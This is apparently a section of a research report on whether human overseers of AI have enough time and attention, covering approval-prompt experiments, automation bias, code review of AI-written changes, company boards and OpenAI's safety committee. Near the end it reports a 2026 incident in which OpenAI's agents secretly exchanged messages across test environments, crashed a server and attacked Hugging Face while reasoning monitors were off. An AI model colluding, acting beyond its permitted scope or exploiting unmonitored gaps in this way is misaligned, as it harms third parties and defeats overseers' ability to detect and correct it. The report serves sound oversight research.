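Someone who reviews an AI developer's safety report does similar work to a patent examiner. She reads a document by people who want approval, looks for evidence against it and has to explain any objection. The patent results suggest that with less time she will still finish the review, but will make fewer objections that require connecting several pieces of evidence. She can quickly check that the developer ran every required test, but would probably stop looking for test results that together undermine the argument for release, because that takes longer.

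The direction of a reviewer's mistakes will depend on what happens when her time runs out. A patent examiner who has not written an objection has to grant the patent. If an AI release goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, a lack of time will also favour release. If she must first find the evidence sufficient, a lack of time should delay the release, unless she also faces a launch date. The evidence from FDA drug reviews gives reason to expect that launch dates matter, but it cannot show how much, because the findings on the FDA's deadlines are disputed.

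Cohen and colleagues propose holding drugs for a second look in January if they were approved in a year-end rush. An AI developer could do the same with approvals granted in the last days before a launch. The second look would have to come before the release, because once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall it the way a regulator can withdraw a drug.

The size of the patent effect does not carry over to AI oversight. Patent examiners handle large numbers of applications under settled legal standards, and can search a public archive for evidence the applicant left out. An AI developer may produce only a few major safety reports a year, the standards are new, and most of the evidence belongs to the developer. Extra hours are worth less to a reviewer who cannot run her own tests or see the underlying records, and the 737 MAX case suggests she may not know which records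 to request.

Bank supervision is the closer comparison for a public body that oversees several AI developers. A crisis at the largest developer would probably draw the body's staff away from overseeing the smaller ones. That would be sensible if danger grows with company size, as it broadly does in banking, but a small AI developer with a highly capable model could be an exception.

AI overseers could also copy the patent study's method of measuring mistakes. European and Japanese examiners, who had more resources, in effect re-examined a sample of American decisions. Similarly, an AI developer or regulator could give some already approved safety reports to a second reviewer with twice the hours, without telling her the first decision, and count the serious problems that only she found. This would miss any danger the reports don't reveal, but it could identify mistakes without waiting for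 an accident.

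## Experiments and usage data on people who approve AI actions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured users' catch rate directly, by planting a dangerous command among an AI agent's ordinary requests.

The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

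Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They did not make up for what the check missed, perhaps because the commands it allowed also looked less dangerous to people.

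The study's average is precise to within about two percentage points either way, but with only one planted command per person, the study cannot show how people differ. The same average could arise if one tester in seven reads every prompt or if everybody reads about one prompt in seven. An organisation could solve the first problem by choosing its reviewers better, but not the second.

Anthropic released these figures while making the check its default, so it had a commercial reason to compare the check with careless review. Simon Willison, an independent developer, finds it believable that people who must constantly approve actions stop paying attention. He also points out that the check missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. The planted commands were of the type the check is meant to block. When Anthropic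 introduced the feature, it reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop fits vigilance decline, the tendency of people to notice fewer targets the longer they keep watch.

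Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people instead of tracking each person as they tired. The testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start. If so, the figures overstate how much any individual's performance declined.

Even at face value, the decline explains very little of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143. The extra 36 are 4% of the 910 who approved it. Even the testers who saw it early did worse than Turan's simulated reviewer, who stops 20% at her most tired.

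A lighter load within the session would therefore not have fixed the problem. Fatigue in a broader sense could still explain more of it, because over months of ordinary work some testers may have picked up a habit of approving prompts, which a rest before the session would not remove.

The decline matters for how many prompts to show because, as in Turan's model, each extra prompt makes the user slightly worse at all the later ones. At the start of a session, the user has a 17% chance of stopping an extra command if it is dangerous. Over a long session, however, the small losses on later prompts add up to the whole fall from 17% to 5%, or 12 percentage points. The extra prompt therefore increases the number of dangerous commands caught only if its command is at least 70% as likely to be dangerous as the ones that follow (12 ÷ 17). By these figures, asking about a command that is much safer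 than average means that fewer dangerous commands are caught overall.

A visible failure can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants could run. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They fixed 12 of the 24 that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of the 11 where one correct task came in between. Those 11 came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

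Over the whole session, however, participants improved. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Six tasks may be too few to tire anyone. But the result shows that a reviewer's catch rate doesn't have to fall over time if she learns what she missed, though a user who approves a bad command often never does.

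### Expertise and stakes

An alert reviewer can still fail to recognise a danger. In the same experiment, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject helped more than knowing the tool. Anthropic describes its testers as professionals and the planted commands as clearly dangerous, but it does not report whether the more skilled testers caught more of them.

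Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the longer time went to fixing the defect, so the difference does not prove that longer checking finds more defects. Participants also could not tell when they should spend longer. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

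Low stakes probably made Anthropic's testers less careful too. Their own files were safe, and their goal was to finish a programming task. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked important work closely and accepted unimportant output without much thought. Someone whose own database is at risk may well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

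### When danger is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in X-ray reading and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of the cancerous images, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

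Much of this effect comes from a change in how readily people report a target. As targets become rarer, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Epping and colleagues tested this on 290 users of an app where people compete to label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. The users also saw practice images on which they learned the right answer, and either 20% or 50% of these were cancerous. Users whose practice images were 50% cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels, but raised more false alarms. Nobody had a time limit, so more time would not have solved the problem.

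Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. In the students' data, a majority vote among seven people missed more of the rare cells than a single person did. If each reviewer independently catches a share p of the dangerous items, a majority of three catches p²(3 − 2p), which is less than p when p is below one half. Three reviewers as good as Anthropic's testers would catch 5% of dangerous commands by majority vote, or 35% if any one of them could block a command. The 35% figure is optimistic because people who see the same run of harmless items tend to miss the same dangers.

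For a tester in Anthropic's study who had already seen 50 prompts, fewer than 2% of them were dangerous. People catch much more in experiments where bad actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, and they did so selectively. 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

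Yan's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that rarity explains the whole difference. For a second group, an AI model approved eight of the harmless actions, so participants saw ten prompts instead of 18. The same seven overreaching actions then made up 70% of the prompts instead of 39%. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so neither a lighter load nor a higher share of bad actions helped within that range, though 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

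A more likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that Anthropic's testers were trying to write software and the prompts interrupted them, while Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions. If so, attention would be a large part of the problem even for a fresh tester. But the studies also differed in the people, the actions and how often the actions were dangerous, so comparing them cannot settle whether this explains the gap.

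A third group in Yan's study set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three, so wanting to make each decision themselves evidently did not lead them to examine it closely. The group blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions overall, but recruitment into it was not fully random.

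### Prompts that hide the danger

A reviewer who reads carefully can still approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports involving both.

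The danger may also lie in earlier steps. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the recipient and the file name look fine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt.

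| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

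Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from arranging it around the consequence could be due to chance, because only 20 people saw each type of prompt.

Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. A user who receives 100 requests a day would spend 27 minutes on them with the short description and 55 minutes with the version that stopped the most unsafe requests. Clearer prompts therefore inform reviewers better partly by taking more of their time, and would help less with someone who never reads past the first line. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently from volunteers who saw one in half of their requests.

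Unclear wording is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's result, because the danger was in the text of the planted command. In real failures, the problem is often not visible in the latest command. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but a prompt that displays only the latest command omits this earlier record.

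### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. An approval prompt encourages this bias because the agent has already chosen the action and the user only has to agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

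In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip their own checks especially when they have a lot to think about. If so, we would expect reviewers in a hurry to defer to the machine more often.

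In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not change this rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, but the experts could make this mistake only when they were right and the AI system was wrong, which was not the case in most assessments. A study of 46 physicians shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked them questions about skin disease before and after showing them an AI system's answer and its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They gave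 up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI system in only 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But the physician had started out right and the system was wrong in only 48 decisions, and the physicians gave up their correct answer in 35% of those.

The physicians gave way in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were discriminating, not blindly deferential. However, a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more inclined to think that a source supports it, which could explain part of the difference. Still, these physicians looked at the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, rather than clicking without reading, so more time would help only if they used it to check the sources more critically.

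Experts can also miss errors in work that they do every day. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That is roughly double the rate of Anthropic's testers, but most of the errors would still have reached a patient.

### What users do outside experiments

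Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate alone does not prove it. If one request in a hundred were unacceptable, a user who read every word and never made a mistake would still approve 99%.

Users reject about 3% of all prompts, and most prompts are harmless. In the experiment, testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands. If they refused harmless prompts about as often as ordinary users do, the danger barely affected their answers. Anthropic does not report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so this is a guess.

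The 97% figure covers only requests that still reach a person, and many users bypass some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful commands. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some of these commands run without a prompt.

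Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than growing trust in the agent.

Some users may also be paying attention by watching the agent work and interrupting it when necessary. Anthropic's figures from earlier in 2026, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users approve more actions automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly found that developers who oversee an agent this way read its approval requests less closely. Watching works well when an agent is slowly going off course, but it is not much use against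 a single command that deletes a database before anyone can react.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends more direct tests of attention than the approval rate. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output, or check whether review times shrink while approvals stay constant. Another warning sign is when review times do not rise as the agent's work becomes more complex.

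Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

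These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the check was optional at the time. People who worked on live systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm regardless of who reviewed the commands. A harmful command in a manual session may also never have reached the user for review, because many people let some commands run without approval.

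The flagging could also create a difference in harm rates even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all ten. If the systems flag 160 manual sessions per 10,000 but 400 automated ones, perhaps because automated sessions run longer and contain more minor problems, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of flagged automated sessions contain serious harm. The real figures are consistent with the experiment, but they add little independent evidence that the automated check is safer than a person.

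### Reviewing code that AI wrote

In code review, a developer or an AI agent proposes a change to a shared program in a pull request, and a reviewer decides whether to accept it. Unlike a permission prompt, a pull request can wait in a queue, so it puts a different kind of pressure on the reviewer.

AI-written code appears to need more review for each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. If every round takes equally long, a reviewer with time for 100 human-written changes could review 89 AI-written ones. Agents can also produce changes much faster than people.

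In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests in 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the change.

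Yu and colleagues think that habituation is the best explanation, meaning that reviewers looked less closely after many uneventful reviews. They acknowledge that they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved. The drop in comments does not rule out better code, because reviewers who find less to object to have less to write. Yu and colleagues and a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), both tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time, and both found that approval rose with experience rather than with the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to tell apart.

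The median time between a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. If reviewers had scrutinized each change as closely as before, a heavier workload would have lengthened the wait without reducing the number of comments. Longer waits together with fewer comments suggest that some reviewers were too busy to start reviews promptly or to scrutinize each change as closely, although they may simply have given AI-written changes a lower priority.

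*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes in popular projects and found no recorded review of any kind for 61%. People took part in reviewing 5,350, or 16%. Some maintainers will have read the code without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by people is higher.

That situation may have been temporary. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of the AI-written changes accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. They regard this as the opposite of habituation. But both findings could be true, because a project can start requiring review of every change while each reviewer looks less closely.

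Researchers also disagree about how much discussion AI-written changes attract. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of AI-written changes than of human-written ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on the AI-written changes for four of the five agents it examined. Automated reviewers also comment, so a study that counts their comments will overstate how much work people did.

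Some of Agarwal and colleagues' results reversed depending on whether they counted the developer who had set the agent to work as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the AI-written changes, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent reviewer. Developers usually want the changes they request to be accepted, so part of the rise in human review may not have added an independent check.

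## How much time boards and AI safety committees have

Company boards have more subjects to oversee than they used to, but disclosures by listed companies show that their boards' meeting time has grown little. Much less information is public about the safety committees of AI developers.

### More subjects, the same number of meetings

The boards of large US companies met 7.7 times on average in 2024, slightly less often than ten years earlier, and had about 11 members in both years. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) compares these figures with the growing list of subjects that boards are supposed to oversee. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress gave boards an active role in overseeing financial reporting. Regulators have since added money laundering, banks' capital, data security and climate risk. Several investors have also pledged to vote against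 directors whose companies oversee AI risks badly.

Courts have also started to look at how boards spend their time. A Delaware court criticised Boeing's board because none of its committees was specifically responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. After the first 737 MAX crash, the board also spent more time on public relations than on safety. In another case, the court criticised an audit committee that met sporadically and spent five minutes on reporting requirements. After each such ruling, law firms advised directors to set up new committees and schedule regular reports on compliance.

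Boards could pass the extra work to committees, but committees do not meet much more often either. Shapira and colleagues counted every board and committee meeting at the 24 largest companies in the S&P 500. The average company held 32.8 meetings in 2005, 37.8 in 2015 and 34.9 in 2023. The total fell after 2015, and the increase of about two meetings over the full 18 years is very small compared with the growth in duties.

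Amazon and Lockheed Martin each gave an existing committee responsibility for environmental and social issues in 2018. Both committees met four times a year before and after the change, except for one year afterwards when Amazon's met five times. If the meetings did not get longer, any time spent on the new subject came from older duties. A minority of companies created new committees instead. By 2024, 14.9% of S&P 500 companies had a technology committee, 12.9% had one for environmental and social issues, and 2.4% had one for cybersecurity.

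These figures count meetings, not hours, so they would stay the same if a committee made each of its four meetings an hour longer. Directors may also do more between meetings, according to several of the eight directors and board advisers whom Shapira and colleagues interviewed, but nobody keeps statistics on informal calls. Shapira and colleagues doubt that calls solve the problem, since boards make their decisions in formal meetings. One interviewee said that when directors talk informally, the whole board loses the chance to think an issue through together.

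### What boards leave out

The same interviewee described having ten issues to raise and choosing three. He left the other seven unaddressed or tried to deal with them on the sidelines of the meeting.

Directors also have little time to read. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by a board advisory firm, which found that a director of a large company receives about 600 pages before a meeting and spends three or four hours on them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. In the same firm's research, 57% of directors had trouble picking out the key messages in their papers, and 42% said that managers were not open enough about bad news. The firm sells advice to boards, so it has a reason to emphasise their problems. But if the figures are roughly right, a manager could keep an awkward finding from most directors by placing it deep in the papers.

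Shapira and colleagues think that overloaded boards also choose the wrong subjects. They call this "defensive agenda-setting", meaning that directors spend time on whatever a court, regulator or investor might later ask about, even when something else matters more. The multitask model predicts similar behaviour, because the minutes of a meeting show that the board discussed a subject but not how well. A legal duty to oversee AI safety would probably get the subject onto the agenda, but the board could satisfy the duty with a ten-minute presentation.

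The central claim of *Board Overload* is that boards are constrained by the time directors have to deliberate together, not by any one director's hours, skills or information. The meeting records support part of this claim by showing that duties have grown much faster than meetings, but they don't show that oversight has got worse as a result. Shapira and colleagues did not measure failures such as misstated accounts, and they interviewed only a small group of people, found mostly through personal referrals.

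In the *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) by Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors, 74% of 751 US directors said they had enough time in board meetings to cover the relevant topics. However, 41% wanted more discussion of AI. Directors may also be poor judges of what their board has failed to discuss, so the 74% figure is weak evidence that meetings are long enough.

Shapira and colleagues doubt that more meetings would do much to improve oversight. Directors tire in long meetings, and almost all S&P 500 companies now pay them a fixed fee regardless of how often they meet. A board that met every two weeks might start running the company instead of overseeing its managers. Directors might also spend any extra time on the subjects that already dominate the agenda. If this is right, boards lack good judgement about priorities, or the freedom to act on it, at least as much as they lack time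 together.

Changing who sits on the board has similar drawbacks. Company employees would bring more knowledge but less independence, and may give low priority to subjects that reflect badly on the chief executive. A specialist in a field such as cybersecurity or AI understands the papers faster, but overstretched colleagues may then defer to the specialist instead of asking their own questions.

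A separate committee ensures that some directors discuss a subject, but the rest of the board may hear nothing about it. SolarWinds, a software company that supplied US government agencies, had a board committee responsible for cybersecurity. According to shareholders who sued, the committee did not raise cybersecurity with the full board in the two years before hackers breached the company's systems. An AI developer's safety committee could fail in the same way unless it can stop a release without the full board's agreement.

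Shapira and colleagues want regulators to tell companies what to achieve and stop requiring board involvement. This approach works best when a regulator can state the required result, such as a limit on carbon emissions. It is harder to apply to advanced AI because there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe enough. Until there is one, rules will have to rely partly on the judgement of named people, so how much time those people have will matter.

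### How many hours directors report

The most recent US figure comes from a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that independent directors' annual time commitment rose over the previous decade from less than 250 hours to more than 300, or about six hours a week.

This increase is some evidence against the idea that boards have a fixed capacity. Directors seem to have found at least 50 more hours a year, and if formal meetings have not become much longer, most of those hours were spent outside them. The increase also fits the claim in *Board Overload* that directors are doing more work individually without spending more time together. Sikora warns that directors cannot keep increasing their hours without raising doubts about their independence.

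Self-reported hours can mislead, however. In Spencer Stuart's surveys, directors reported an average of 278 hours of board work a year in 2023 and 200 in 2024, yet 70% of the directors in the 2024 survey said their hours had increased. The 2024 average came from all 751 US respondents, but the 2023 average came from only 95 people who answered a follow-up survey, and they may well have been those who take the job most seriously.

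The mix of companies also changed. The averages imply that about three-quarters of the 95 served on listed companies' boards, compared with 61% of the larger group. This explains only part of the drop, because the average for directors of listed companies also fell, from 321 hours to 242. The 2023 edition of Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* asked about each director's most complex board, so its average overstates the time directors spend on an ordinary board. All these totals include travel time, which adds no scrutiny.

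Banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) must show the ECB that candidates for their boards have enough time for the job. The ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM*, published in February 2026, covers 4,200 assessments made between 2022 and early 2025. Non-executive directors, who don't manage the bank, declared an average of 28 days a year (224 hours, at eight hours a day), with a range of 10 to 60 days. At banks with more than €100 billion in assets, the average was 52.7 days, so a large and complicated institution seems to need about twice the usual time.

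The declared average was 22.2 days in 2019, when the ECB first published these figures. The ECB treats the increase since then as a real improvement, and it may be one. But candidates have known since 2019 what a normal answer is, and someone seeking approval has little reason to declare less. The ECB warns that the declared time may differ from the time directors actually spend. On average, these directors held four directorships and declared 195.5 days a year across all their positions.

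Company boards seldom cite busyness as a reason to replace a director. In Spencer Stuart's *Nominating/Governance Chair Survey 2025*, 29% of nominating committee chairs said that at least one of their directors should be replaced. Of those, 22% gave too much outside work as a reason, which is about 6% of everyone surveyed. They mentioned long tenure much more often. Masulis and Zhang found that outside events distracted about 22% of independent directors in a typical year. Most distractions are temporary, so chairs may reasonably tolerate them. Chairs may also fail to notice when a colleague still attends meetings but has stopped preparing for them.

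The average time directors spend on all board work is a poor guide to the time they spend on any one subject. A director who spends 300 hours a year on a board, and a tenth of that on AI safety, spends two and a half hours a month on AI safety. Of the listed-company directors who answered Spencer Stuart's 2023 question about audit committees, 43% spent at least six hours a month on that work at their most demanding board. With a dedicated safety committee, directors could spend closer to that much time on AI safety.

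### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has stronger powers than most board committees. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and oversees safety and security at both. Under the agreements that let OpenAI restructure, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how often the committee has to approve something.

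The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, and that these requests also led to delays. According to Kolter, the company did not push back.

This testimony is good evidence that the committee has some authority and is willing to use it, and it suggests that a release can wait while directors ask questions. It does not show how carefully the committee examines models. Two formal delays could be many or few, depending on how many releases the committee reviewed and how many of those had serious problems.

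#### The members' other work

The committee draws its members from the Foundation's board. Before September 2026 the board had ten directors, and at least five of them ran companies:

- Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a question-and-answer site whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer.
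- David Vélez leads the digital bank Nubank.
- Robin Vince leads the bank BNY.

The others were Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's own board. The safety committee's members come from this group of directors, but not every director sits on it.

Not For Private Gain lists several of these posts as possible conflicts of interest, because Nubank and BNY are also OpenAI customers. The posts also take up time. Natural experiments on distracted directors suggest that a crisis at Quora or BNY could reduce the attention its chief executive gives to OpenAI, even if that person's loyalty did not change. Selling shares or declining a contract would reduce a conflict of interest, but it would not give a chief executive more time for OpenAI.

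In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to satisfy a condition of the restructuring, which required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's by late October 2026.

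Christiano makes the committee more expert and more independent of the company's board. He can probably understand a technical safety report faster than a banker could, so his appointment may also save some time. With both Kolter and Christiano on the committee, the other members are less likely to depend on a single specialist. But Christiano also has another job, advising the US government.

#### Who does the work between meetings

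Not For Private Gain criticises the committee because all its members are part-time directors, and says there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced work on grants and general operations. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and is campaigning for stricter control of OpenAI, but these facts come largely from the Foundation's announcements and court testimony.

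Taylor's testimony suggests that the Foundation's leaders do not see oversight as a job for its staff. When asked whether the nonprofit employed people for AI safety research, he said it was a grantmaking organisation and the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer does not prove that the committee works without help.

The committee may have support that outsiders cannot see. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs, free of charge, but the detailed contract is not public. If company employees prepare the committee's papers and investigate its questions, directors would need fewer hours, but they would depend on employees of the company they are supposed to check. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to its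 technology. The announcement of Christiano's appointment mentions no new staff, so it addresses only part of the criticism.

A part-time committee depends on somebody else to notice problems between its meetings. This is a stronger objection than the directors' part-time status by itself, because a full-time job at OpenAI would make them less independent.

### What people noticed before the July 2026 attack

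The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious test of OpenAI's oversight so far. The signs were visible for two months before the company understood them. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team saw agents in separate test environments exchanging messages | The team did not understand the significance |
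| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reported an attack | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible |
| July 21 | – | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

The agents had been exchanging messages since May 12, 65 days before Hugging Face's report. OpenAI discovered that its own models had carried out the attack about a week after it happened, by which time the victim had already noticed it.

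Human reviewers could not have replaced automated monitoring here by reading more. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, a person would have needed 194 hours to read them, or about two-thirds of the time a typical director spends on board work in a year. Automated monitors can read that much, but OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. Whether somebody had decided to leave them off or nobody had checked that they were on, a reviewer could have found the gap in minutes by asking which tests ran without monitors.

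It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the messages in May or the suspicious activity in June. If nobody did, more time would have helped its members learn of the danger only if they had used it to ask about monitoring, or had employed someone to ask. If the committee did know, its members may have lacked time to pursue the warnings, or may have misjudged them as the company's own responders did. The record shows gaps in monitoring, but not that directors' lack of time caused them.

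OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. This gives part-time directors a large task just as the company is preparing more capable models. The incident is an attention shock, though one that draws attention towards safety. If the committee examines the investigation closely, it might have less time to review the next release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is another sign that routine safety work can slip. The company had promised to review the document at least once a year. By September 2026 the published version was 17 months old and still described the company as it was before the restructuring. It also lacked specific safeguards for models with critical capabilities, although OpenAI had by then classified its Astra model as critical for cyberattacks. Staff may have reviewed the document without changing it. In August, after the attack, OpenAI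 said it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime. Overstretched people often postpone reviews that have no outside deadline, but the company may equally have given the work a low priority.

### Anthropic's board, its trust and an outside review

Anthropic asks for its directors' attention later in the process than OpenAI, whose committee can delay a model during its final review. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each Risk Report after two executives have approved it. There are two to four of these reports a year, few enough for a part-time overseer to read closely. But unless a decision needs their explicit approval, careful reading will mostly affect what the company does next.

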